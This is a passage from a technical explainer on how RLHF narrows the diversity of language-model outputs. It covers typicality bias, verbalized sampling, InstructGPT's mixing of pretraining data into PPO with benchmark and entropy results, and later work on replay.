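| 10 | 11 | 98.9 | 1.1 |

If raters favour typical answers, a weaker KL penalty makes the familiar joke more dominant, whereas without that bias equally good answers would keep their reference proportions at any β. A better reward model would not help, because one that fitted the ratings perfectly would reproduce their bias. Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more comparisons would not remove it either.

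The formula assumes that the base model is also the reference model. In InstructGPT the reference was the SFT model, so the target would be the SFT model's distribution multiplied by the base model's distribution raised to the power α/β. This target still favours familiar answers, but it sharpens the reference distribution only to the extent that both models give high probability to the same answers.

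### How strong is the bias?

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical response was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from the base model Llama 3.1 405B and at 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

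The association is clear, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness. If base models give clear writing a higher probability, some of the apparent bias is a reasonable preference for clarity. Length could also explain the association, and the main estimate did not adjust for it. Raters often favour longer responses, which may look more typical because later words have more context and are usually easier to predict.

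The size of the effect on a trained model is even less certain. Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.05 into the formula gives an exponent of 12.4, which would turn the 60–40 split into 99.3 to 0.7. But the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. For two 100-token answers, α must therefore be divided by 100, which lowers the exponent to about 1.11 and makes the split only 61 to 39.

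At that value of β, the measured bias would sharpen long answers about as much as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9. For two ten-token answers, the exponent is 2.14 and the split is 70 to 30. The bias could matter more for names, numbers and other short answers, if raters are equally biased about those.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models, which gave the preferred response the higher probability 54 to 62 percent of the time. This check did not control for correctness, so raters may have preferred good answers that also happened to be more probable. GPT-4 rated the responses in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so that result is not evidence about human ratings.

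A reward model can also acquire biases that its raters don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, presented at ICLR 2026, tested five features of responses: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. When the researchers exaggerated a feature, reward models favoured the altered response more than 60 percent of the time. The features had a slight negative correlation with human preference labels, averaging −0.12. A reward model's preference for a stock style therefore does not prove that people wanted that style.

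### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues used their theory to design a prompt, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks the model to write five possible responses and give each a probability. Users can also ask for only unlikely responses, for example those with probabilities below 0.10.

The reasoning starts with a model so collapsed that it gives only its most likely output to any prompt. It always answers a request for a joke with the same joke, but it answers a request for five jokes with a list of five. If the model also gives each joke a probability, software can pick one at random using those probabilities. In principle this could recover the base model's distribution. The proof shows that such a list could contain the right probabilities, but not that a trained model will write them.

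In simple cases, the model may come close to the distribution in pretraining data. When asked for US states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures that, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often the states appear in a large pretraining corpus, with a divergence of 0.12. Ordinary requests for a state mostly produced a few answers, such as California and Texas.

The main tests covered poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses to each prompt. Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity, measured with embeddings, as asking for one response at a time. In one example, five ordinary requests for a joke about cars all produced the same pun about a fork in the road, while verbalized sampling produced five different jokes. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

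| Task | One response per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list, while for stories nearly all of it came with the request for probabilities. The diversity scores depend only on the texts, so asking for probabilities must have changed what the models wrote.

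A model can also avoid repeating itself when it writes several answers in one reply, as it did when West and Potts asked for ten random numbers. This helps someone who wants five ideas, but the model might still give the same answer to different people who each ask for one.

Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The quality of the poems, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stayed about the same, although the more complicated prompt made some smaller models write worse. The method takes more compute than asking for a single answer, because the model has to write all the alternatives.

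The extra variety was useful for generating training data in mathematics. The researchers had two models write 1,000 competition problems with each prompting method, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. Without this fine-tuning, the smaller models' average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8 percent. It fell to 30.6 percent with the repetitive problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3 percent with plain lists and 36.1 percent with verbalized sampling.

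### Does the prompt's success confirm the cause?

The results show that trained models can still produce much of the variety missing from their ordinary answers, but not that typicality bias caused the narrowing. Asking for several answers could work just as well if the cause were imitation during SFT, or if reinforcement learning had favoured common answers simply because it sampled them more often.

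One of the paper's experiments suggests that SFT, rather than raters' preference for typical answers, caused much of the loss of diversity. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model's poems at successive stages of training. With ordinary prompts, diversity fell from 45.4 percent for the base model to 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO. About 70 percent of the loss occurred before the model was trained on any comparisons between answers. With verbalized sampling, diversity stayed around 30 percent at each stage after the base model, so the prompt also recovered some of the variety that SFT had suppressed.

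Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar problem in a version of Mistral-7B whose developers describe SFT but no RLHF. They asked models to choose among options with stated probabilities and measured the gap between the requested and actual shares on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gap was 0.20 for the base model and 0.45 after instruction tuning.

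A narrow set of examples can also teach a model a habit directly. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's recurring stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Other tests cast doubt on whether the probabilities are essential to the prompt. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it answered A in all 200 separate calls. Across five such tasks, the average gap from the requested proportions was 0.52 with separate calls, but only 0.03 both when the model wrote a list of examples and when it stated the probabilities. The right proportions are easy to describe in these tasks because the prompt supplies them.

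A harder test used 100 questions from US opinion surveys, where the model had to estimate the proportions itself. The gap between GPT-4o's results and the real ones was 0.22 when it was asked directly for the distribution of answers, and 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people. So a model can estimate reasonably well how opinions divide and still fail to reproduce that division in separate answers.

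*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request reached 92.8 percent coverage, compared with 77.6 percent for the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Most of this difference seems to come from the placement of the instruction. When the researchers moved the plain request to the system prompt, where the verbalized-sampling instruction goes, coverage fell to 76.3 percent.

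Researchers could test the theory directly by training two models that differ only in whether the reward includes the preference for typical text. If the theory is right, the model trained without that preference should keep more variety under ordinary prompts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they list correcting biased reward models as future work.

### Scoring one response at a time

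Paul Christiano described a limitation that would remain even if raters had no bias towards familiar text. The reward model scores one response to one prompt at a time, so the score can't depend on what else the policy would have said. If someone asks for a random number from 1 to 10 and the model replies "7", a rater can't tell whether it chose at random or always says 7.

Suppose a user wants two names for a horse. Two copies of the same name are worth 1 to the user, and two different names are worth 1.8. If the model knows two equally good names and gives the first with probability p, the average value of two independent answers is

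1 + 0.8 · 2p(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1.4, while a model that always gives the same name gets 1. But a reward model that scores each name separately gives both policies the same average reward.

Christiano thought that RLHF could still learn to randomise sensibly, but might need orders of magnitude more labels. One likely reason is that the scores would have to be very accurate. At β = 0.05, an error of 0.1 in the score of one of two equally good answers changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of 7.4.

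A judge that sees several responses together could reward variety. *Evaluation Blindness* notes that a language model can partly detect collapse when prompted to assess diversity, but that most RLHF training does not measure diversity.

### One score for raters who disagree

A single score also has to represent many people's preferences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people compared the same responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where they had at most slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and found that most involved taste or different readings of the request. The right level of detail was a factor in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample, while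 errors in the responses were a factor in 14 and 24 percent.

Disagreement among raters need not narrow a model's outputs, because an accurate reward model gives two responses equal scores when raters are evenly split. But the reward models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained did not reliably distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority votes gave the higher-scoring response an average 79.8 percent chance of winning when raters disagreed and 78.6 percent when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the average was only slightly lower for contested pairs, at 72.2 percent compared with 75.1 percent for agreed ones.

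Training on every individual vote made the MultiPref model less confident overall, but the two figures were still almost equal, at 66.3 and 66.9 percent. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues found a related problem using 25 human ratings for each example. Reward models matched people's ratings less well when responses were similar in overall quality but valued differently by different people.

Even accurate averaging can favour an answer that is nobody's first choice. Skobelev and colleagues cite a result that pooling raters with different standards amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose a third of raters prefer a witty poem, a third a solemn one and a third a surreal one, but everyone's second choice is a bland one. The bland poem beats each of the others in two thirds of comparisons, so its score is 0.69 higher than theirs. At β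 = 0.05, that lead multiplies its odds against each of them by about a million.

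## How did InstructGPT mix pretraining data into reinforcement learning, and what did that preserve?

OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning because that training had lowered the model's scores on public benchmarks. The mixing recovered most of those losses. Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether it also kept the model's answers varied. Their closest test compared the probabilities that the models gave to pairs of ready-made sentences. With the mixing, InstructGPT spread these probabilities as evenly as GPT-3 did when the sentences stood alone, but much less evenly than GPT-3 when an instruction came first.

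OpenAI worried about the lost scores partly because developers who need a model to read or translate well might avoid one trained to follow people's wishes if that training weakened those skills. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the models, presents mixing in pretraining data as a simple way to keep this "alignment tax" low.

Ouyang and colleagues trained some models without the extra text, which they call PPO, and others with it, which they call PPO-ptx. "InstructGPT" normally means the PPO-ptx models. The versions that OpenAI offered to customers in January 2022 used the same human feedback but a slightly different training method, so the research models' published results may not carry over exactly to the product.

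### The added term

Training maximises the following objective:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(d) ]

The first average is the basic RLHF objective, with prompts from OpenAI's customers. In the second average, d is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and log π(d) is its log-probability under the policy. Maximising the second average alone would be ordinary pretraining.

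OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. Rewards and log-probabilities are on different scales, so this γ doesn't mean that predicting documents counted 28 times as much as pleasing raters. With β at 0.02, the first part of the objective has a very narrow target, which was 98.5 percent tea in the earlier example with three drinks.

PPO and PPO-ptx both started from an SFT model trained for two passes over the contractors' demonstrations, with 10 percent pretraining data mixed in. This model was also the reference model, π_ref, for the KL penalty. OpenAI used a different SFT model as the baseline in its results, trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations. So even the PPO models had some extra training on pretraining text before reinforcement learning.

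### One round of training

Each round uses 512 prompts. The policy writes a response to each at a temperature of 1, the reward model scores the responses, and the software subtracts the KL penalty, which it computes token by token. The software then splits the 512 responses at random into eight groups of 64. For each group, it changes the weights once:

1. It computes the PPO gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. PPO's clipping removes any incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20 percent in one round.
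2. It computes the gradient for predicting pretraining text better and multiplies it by 27.8. OpenAI used eight pretraining passages for every response, which makes 512 passages for each group if it spread them evenly.
3. It adds the two gradients together and moves the weights in the combined direction.

After each round of eight such updates, the policy writes new responses with its new weights. OpenAI trained every model on 256,000 responses, over 500 rounds and 4,000 updates. PPO-ptx also used about 2 million pretraining passages. There were only about 31,000 different prompts, so the policy answered each about eight times. OpenAI kept a moving average of the weights in both the PPO and the PPO-ptx runs, so the averaging can't explain differences between them.

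The extra text doubled the training time. Even so, training the largest PPO-ptx model, with 175 billion parameters, took less than 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Two restraints on different text

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper whose method InstructGPT followed, gives two reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus that deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Protecting variety was therefore one of the penalty's original purposes, though the InstructGPT paper mentions only over-optimisation.

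The KL penalty applies to the policy's own responses to customers' prompts. The pretraining term applies to passages that the policy did not write, most of which have nothing to do with customers' requests. If D is the distribution of pretraining text and H(D) is its entropy, the average in the added term is

E[ log π(d) ] = −H(D) − KL( D ‖ π )

Training can't change H(D), so maximising this average minimises the forward KL divergence between the pretraining text and the policy. Forward KL favours a spread-out distribution, but here only over the ways documents continue.

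In the drinks example, the KL penalty doesn't prevent the policy from moving from the reference model's proportions to 98.5 percent tea. The move gives a KL divergence of 1.11 in natural logarithms, which at β = 0.02 reduces the objective by about 0.02, while the average reward rises by about 0.07. Pretraining documents that name someone's favourite drink might mention coffee, tea and cocoa in the original proportions of 50, 30 and 20 percent. If the policy also expected tea 98.5 percent of the time in those documents, its average log-probability for the drink's name would fall from about −1.0 to −3.3, and the pretraining gradient would push strongly against that change.

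But the policy could avoid this loss and still answer "tea" to nearly every customer who asks for a suggestion, by treating documents and requests differently. If no prompt could be mistaken for the beginning of a document, and the model could represent any distribution, the two parts of the objective would depend on separate probabilities. The best distribution of answers to each prompt would then still be π*, the narrow target derived earlier, whatever the value of γ.

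A language model uses the same weights for documents and requests, so training on one can affect the other. The two kinds of text also overlap. Ouyang and colleagues labelled 15.5 percent of the prompts in the reward model's training set as continuation style, meaning that the user supplies the beginning of a text for the model to continue. Mixing in pretraining data might therefore preserve some variety in answers, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

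### Which benchmark scores recovered?

The table shows three of the tests on which PPO lost most, for the 175-billion-parameter models. "Few-shot" prompts include worked examples (four passages with questions for the reading tests, 15 sentence pairs for translation), and "zero-shot" prompts include none. The reading scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation, with higher being better for both. The researchers set the temperature to zero whenever a model had to write an answer, so the scores don't reflect variety.

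| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (SQuADv2) | Few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| Reading (SQuADv2) | Zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| Reading with reasoning (DROP) | Few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| Reading with reasoning (DROP) | Zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English | Few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| French to English | Zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

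With worked examples in the prompt, mixing in pretraining data recovered all of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short text, PPO-ptx scored 82.0 percent, compared with 79.1 for GPT-3 and 75.9 for PPO. That task closely resembles pretraining, so further training on predicting ordinary text may have helped directly. PPO alone raised the few-shot score on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, from 61.4 to 71.1 percent, and PPO-ptx reached 76.5.

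Recovery was weaker without examples in the prompt, especially on DROP, where mixing regained only 15 percent of the loss. Mixing lowered the 6-billion-parameter model's DROP score from 12.34 to 10.64. Reinforcement learning may not have caused much of this loss. The SFT baseline, which had no reinforcement learning, scored 15.79 on zero-shot DROP at the largest size, although it matched GPT-3 when the prompt included examples. Imitating the contractors may have taught the models to phrase answers in a way that the scoring penalises, and the examples in a few-shot prompt may correct this.

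Mixing in pretraining data had little effect on how much raters liked the answers, except that the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than the PPO models on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

#### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA scores were mostly lower with mixing. The test has 817 questions, many about common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. With the standard question-and-answer prompt, automatic graders judged 25 percent of GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 75 percent for PPO and 69 percent for PPO-ptx. When the prompt also told the models to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain, scores fell to 59 percent for PPO and 32 percent for PPO-ptx. The smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size even when people judged the answers.

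This is a plausible side effect of training on web text, which contains the misconceptions the questions ask about. Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing in pretraining data may make undesirable behaviour more likely if the data contains it, and suggest filtering the data. However, the automatic figures don't reliably measure the size of the effect. The paper's acknowledgements thank two colleagues for pointing out that the graders overstated the PPO models' gains. PPO-ptx also did better than PPO in one condition, where the prompt contained the instruction but no example questions.

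### Why not strengthen the KL penalty?

A stronger KL penalty would have been simpler than adding pretraining text, because it needs no extra data. Ouyang and colleagues tried this with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, switching the pretraining term off and raising β in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. Scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. The fall in reward is unsurprising, since at β = 2 the target in the drinks example would raise the probability of tea only from 30 to 31 percent.

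The penalty failed to recover the scores even though the reference model in this sweep was GPT-3 itself, so it was pulling the policy's answers back towards those of a model with no benchmark losses. Using the SFT model as the reference gave similar results. Keeping the policy close to GPT-3 on customers' prompts was evidently not enough to keep it close on reading tests, and Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining text itself was critical. Mixing in that text may likewise fail to preserve variety in answers to customers, because it restrains the policy on different text.

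Varying γ gave better results. On the same small model, values of 20 or more reversed the losses on both reading tests. The reward fell as γ rose, but in some range the scores recovered and the reward fell only a little. The exact value hardly affected people's ratings. The final setting of 27.8 worked well enough at all three model sizes, although some tasks were more sensitive to γ than others.

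The pretraining term could not replace the KL penalty, though. When Ouyang and colleagues kept the mixing and varied the KL coefficient β, people rated the models poorly at both β = 0 and β = 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The model at β = 0 may have been rated poorly because it over-optimised the reward model.

The amount of pretraining text mattered as well as its weight, γ. With only four pretraining passages per response, the policy often became worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on, even with γ unchanged. More passages give a less noisy estimate of the gradient, so each update is more likely to improve predictions on documents in general. Early tests with 32 passages produced better human ratings, but training took several times as long, so OpenAI chose eight as a compromise.

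Mixing in pretraining data slowed the decline in scores but did not completely stop it, and longer training gradually undid some of the benefit. In three runs that continued to 512,000 responses, twice the normal length, the small model's scores on DROP and SQuAD began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

Mixing in pretraining data also made training more stable. Without it, every run of the two smaller models with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged, meaning that training broke down. Mixing also made results less sensitive to the learning rate. OpenAI then chose its final models from these runs by their human ratings, so the PPO and PPO-ptx models may have used different learning rates. If so, some of the difference between their published results could come from the learning rate rather than the pretraining data.

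Pretraining data mixed into the earlier SFT stage seems to have made less difference. Ouyang and colleagues tried starting reinforcement learning from models trained with 0, 10 and 50 percent pretraining data, after one or two passes over the demonstrations. Ten percent gave the best ratings, but they found the policies did not seem very sensitive to the choice.

### The entropy of a choice between two sentences

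The InstructGPT results include one kind of entropy, measured on two tests for social bias. Winogender uses 120 pairs of sentences that differ in a pronoun. In one example, a mechanic calls a customer to report that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs that mostly differ in the group they describe, sometimes indicated only by a name such as Carl or Jerome.

For each pair, Ouyang and colleagues rescaled the total probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences so that they summed to one, then calculated the entropy in bits, which can't exceed 1 for two options. An entropy of 0.74 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, and an entropy of 0.62 to about 85 to 15.

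They repeated the test with an instruction before the sentence. The "respectful" instruction was to complete the sentence politely and without bias, and the "biased" one was to use maximally biased and offensive language. The table shows the average entropies for the 175-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Instruction | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | None | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
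| Winogender | Respectful | 0.796 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| Winogender | Biased | 0.783 | 0.564 | 0.690 |
| CrowS-Pairs | None | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Respectful | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.243 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Biased | 0.353 | 0.223 | 0.205 |

Without an instruction, PPO has lower entropy than GPT-3 on both tests at all three model sizes. PPO-ptx's entropy is within 0.01 bits of GPT-3's in every case.

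With an instruction, PPO-ptx recovers at most part of the entropy that PPO loses. On Winogender, the largest PPO-ptx model regains about 60 percent of the difference between PPO and GPT-3. On CrowS-Pairs, its entropy is slightly below PPO's. Across both tests, both instructions and all three sizes, PPO-ptx has higher entropy than PPO in six of twelve comparisons and lower entropy in the other six, and it never reaches GPT-3's level.

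Lower entropy under the "biased" instruction might just mean that the model is doing what the user asked, but that can't explain lower entropy under the "respectful" instruction, since an unbiased model should find the two sentences about equally likely. On Winogender, the "respectful" instruction raised GPT-3's entropy from 0.735 to 0.796 but lowered PPO-ptx's from 0.737 to 0.696. Ouyang and colleagues say the instructed models seem more certain of their outputs whether or not they are stereotypical.

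The InstructGPT paper uses the entropies to measure bias and draws no conclusions from them about variety. If the entropies also reflect variety, they fit the difference between the pretraining term and the KL penalty. The pretraining term trains the policy directly on documents, and a sentence on its own looks like part of a document. A sentence after an instruction looks more like a response to a customer, where the reward and the KL penalty apply. On this reading, mixing in pretraining data preserved GPT-3's spread of probabilities for ordinary text, but much of the narrowing in responses to instructions remained.

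#### Problems with this evidence

The models did not write any of the sentences in these tests. An entropy calculated from two given sentences can be misleading if the model would almost never produce either. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a billion to one sentence and one in ten billion to the other. The entropy is 0.44 bits, however varied the model's real answers are. This is a particular concern with the instructions, because a chatbot might respond to a request for a polite sentence with something very different from both options.

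A sentence's total probability also depends on things unrelated to bias or variety, such as how common a name is. To avoid this, the original score in *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) compares the probabilities of only the words that the two sentences share, given the words that differ. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the shared words are more probable in the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 percent is ideal.

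A model can do well on one score and badly on the other. If it slightly favours the stereotype in every pair, by 51 to 49, it gets the worst possible result on the original score but an entropy of almost 1. It would get a perfect 50 percent but an entropy near 0 if it strongly favoured the stereotype in half the pairs and the opposite in the other half. Entropy is more relevant for studying variety, but the frequency of names still affects it.

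The tests have many faulty items. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) checked a sample of 100 CrowS-Pairs items and all of Winogender for problems such as spelling mistakes, changes to several words at once and pairs with no meaningful stereotype. They estimate that 3 percent of CrowS-Pairs and 58 percent of Winogender were free of the problems they looked for. The online page for the CrowS-Pairs data now warns that the test may not be a good indicator of social bias. Some of these faults matter less when measuring variety, since a pair needn't express a real stereotype to show how evenly a model divides its probability. But a spelling mistake in only one sentence of a pair would make the split more lopsided for a reason unrelated to variety.

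The entropies also don't show which training stage caused the narrowing. On Winogender without an instruction, the largest SFT baseline had an entropy of 0.503, below PPO's 0.618. But that baseline made eight times as many passes over the demonstrations as the model PPO started from, and had no pretraining text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues give no entropies for the starting model, so the effect of PPO alone is unknown, including whether it restored some of the spread that SFT removed. The comparison between PPO and PPO-ptx is better because both started from the same kind of model, though their learning rates may have differed.

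### The printed answers

For the example answers in the InstructGPT paper, the researchers sampled from InstructGPT at a temperature of 1 but from GPT-3 at 0.7, because GPT-3 performs poorly at high temperatures. InstructGPT's usable answers at the higher temperature suggest that it gave less probability to unsuitable tokens than GPT-3 did, even with pretraining data mixed into reinforcement learning. This narrowing is useful, but it doesn't show whether good alternatives also became rarer.

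Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there is no clear answer, listed several theories, and concluded that it is up to each individual to decide. This ending resembles the stock endings that janus found in text-davinci-002. InstructGPT also said there is no way to accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges partly because they instructed raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Mixing in pretraining text evidently did not remove the habit, although the researchers picked these prompts to illustrate it.

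The InstructGPT paper prints only one InstructGPT answer to each prompt, so its examples can't show how much the answers varied. The larger set of samples that OpenAI released can't show this either, because it comes from the benchmarks, where the temperature was zero. Measuring the effect of mixing in pretraining data on variety would require many answers to the same open-ended requests from both PPO and PPO-ptx, and the paper reports no such comparison.

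## What has later work found about mixing in earlier training data?

Later experiments support OpenAI's finding that mixing in earlier training data reduces forgetting, but they provide much less evidence about variety. None of the studies described here that mixed data into reinforcement learning compared several answers to the same prompt. The closest test is Yun and colleagues' experiment with SFT, in which adding unformatted text made stories only slightly more varied.

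### Why tests of forgetting can miss mode collapse

A model can keep its benchmark scores and still write the same story almost every time. Suppose a model uses one of ten plots when asked for a story, all almost equally likely, but with one about a lighthouse very slightly more likely than the rest. After reinforcement learning, it uses the lighthouse plot 91 percent of the time and each of the other nine 1 percent of the time. The effective number of plots has fallen from about 10 to 1.2.

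Tests of reading, translation or mathematics don't ask for stories, so their scores can stay the same. Even a benchmark of story quality would not show the change if it used a temperature of zero, because the model would write about the lighthouse both before and after training.

### Two replications from 2023

Alibaba's Qwen team added a pretraining term when it trained its early chat models with PPO. The team found that the term worked only with far more pretraining data than PPO data, which fits OpenAI's choice of eight passages for every response. Too large a coefficient on this term held back learning from the reward model, while one that was too small hardly reduced the alignment tax. The team gave no figures for these findings.

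The Qwen team found that the KL penalty was enough to prevent losses on benchmarks outside code and mathematics, including tests of common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension. But in OpenAI's experiments, even a much stronger penalty did not fully restore reading comprehension scores.

The Qwen team set β to 0.04, twice OpenAI's value, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because Qwen's training also rescaled the rewards. The team limited their claim to the reward model they used. That reward model may be the explanation, since one that pushes the policy less to change its behaviour should also cause less forgetting. This remains a guess without scores for both methods on the same model.

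The Qwen team looked at entropy only to compare two ways of sampling responses during training. Excluding the least likely tokens lowered the entropy slightly and made the reward rise faster. The developers kept that setting despite the slight loss of variety.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tested mixing pretraining data into PPO on a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. They evaluated the model on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions on 52 subjects. Scores fell after PPO, but fell less when the training included pretraining data. They show the scores in a bar chart and don't discuss the size of the difference.

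The chart's comparison is also unclear. One bar is for PPO-ptx and another is for PPO-max, the paper's recommended version of PPO, but the paper elsewhere describes PPO-max as already including a pretraining loss. The result therefore supports the direction of OpenAI's finding but provides little evidence about its size.

Zheng and colleagues also found a problem closer to mode collapse. Under ordinary PPO, the policy fell into fixed patterns that earned high rewards without improving its answers. Its responses grew longer and their perplexity fell, which means the model became more certain of each token. A KL penalty kept training stable for longer. An entropy bonus had no clear advantage over the penalty, and changing one of its settings by only 10 percent made training fail.

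PPO-max trained stably for 10,000 steps. But it combines the pretraining loss with a KL penalty, reward limits and several other changes, so the experiment can't show whether the pretraining loss helped prevent the fixed patterns.

### Selected data in Kimi K2

At least one large open model of 2025, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a version of the method. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an extra "PTX loss" during reinforcement learning, computed on high-quality samples that Moonshot's staff selected by hand. Moonshot wanted to stop the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in its reinforcement learning. It reports that the loss substantially improved performance across a broader range of domains, but its account of the method includes no coefficient and no scores for training without the loss.

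The loss may matter more in K2 than in InstructGPT. K2's objective has a term similar to InstructGPT's KL penalty, but it compares the policy with the slightly older version that generated the current responses, not with a fixed model. This limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move, so the selected data is the only fixed reference in the objective.

Selected data is also a different target from raw pretraining text. OpenAI's added term pushes the model to spread its probability as widely as GPT-3's training data is spread, while a loss on selected samples pushes it towards whatever spread remains after selection. If raw text mentions coffee 50% of the time, tea 30% and cocoa 20%, the effective number of drinks is 2.6. If the people choosing samples prefer passages about coffee and the shares become 80%, 15% and 5%, the effective number falls to 1.5.

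The choice of samples could also help. If they included several different good answers to the same request, the loss would act directly on the kind of prompt where collapse occurs. Moonshot doesn't describe the samples in enough detail to tell whether they did.

Moonshot used a separate method to encourage exploration. For creative writing and complex reasoning, it sampled at a high temperature early in training, partly to avoid settling too soon on inferior solutions. It then lowered the temperature because too much randomness made the outputs less reliable.

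Moonshot's later report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives a reinforcement-learning objective with no PTX term. Moonshot may still have used one, since the K2 report also leaves the PTX loss out of its formula and describes it only in a separate paragraph. Either way, two models from one company are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

### Replay during fine-tuning

Researchers usually call mixing in earlier training data "replay". *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning, adding a weighted loss on older data to the loss on the new task. In a small demonstration, replaying text the model had generated itself eliminated forgetting. The amount of forgetting also depended on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset and the learning rates.

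Self-generated replay could in principle protect variety more directly than pretraining text. Developers could collect many answers to each chat prompt from the reference model, then train the policy to keep predicting those answers during reinforcement learning. By the same algebra as for OpenAI's pretraining term, this would be a forward KL penalty on the chat prompts themselves. As in the drinks example, this penalty would soften the collapse without preventing it. The demonstration measured forgetting and did not test whether replay protects variety.

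*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) compares fine-tuning on many kinds of text. Models forgot most when fine-tuned on data very different from their pretraining data, such as a set of mathematics problems, and mixing in pretraining data helped most in those cases. Adding some pretraining data also improved predictions on held-out text from the new domain, especially for small models.

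Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, studied that last effect in detail. They trained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Replaying web text during fine-tuning lowered the loss on the new domain itself. Without replay, the models would have needed 1.09 to 1.87 times as much of the new data to do equally well, depending on the domain. Replay no longer helped with code when three quarters of the code had already appeared during pretraining.

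Kotha and Liang found similar benefits with 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Replaying instruction data improved accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5 percent, and replaying general text improved accuracy on questions in Basque by 2 percent. They measured only performance on the new tasks, not forgetting or variety. Their results suggest that mixing in earlier data need not hurt performance on the new task, which fits OpenAI's observation that the pretraining term made PPO more stable.

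#### Replay during reinforcement learning

In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied replay to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text, on reasoning problems. In some runs they mixed in other tasks, such as finding the object a phrase describes and reading text in images.

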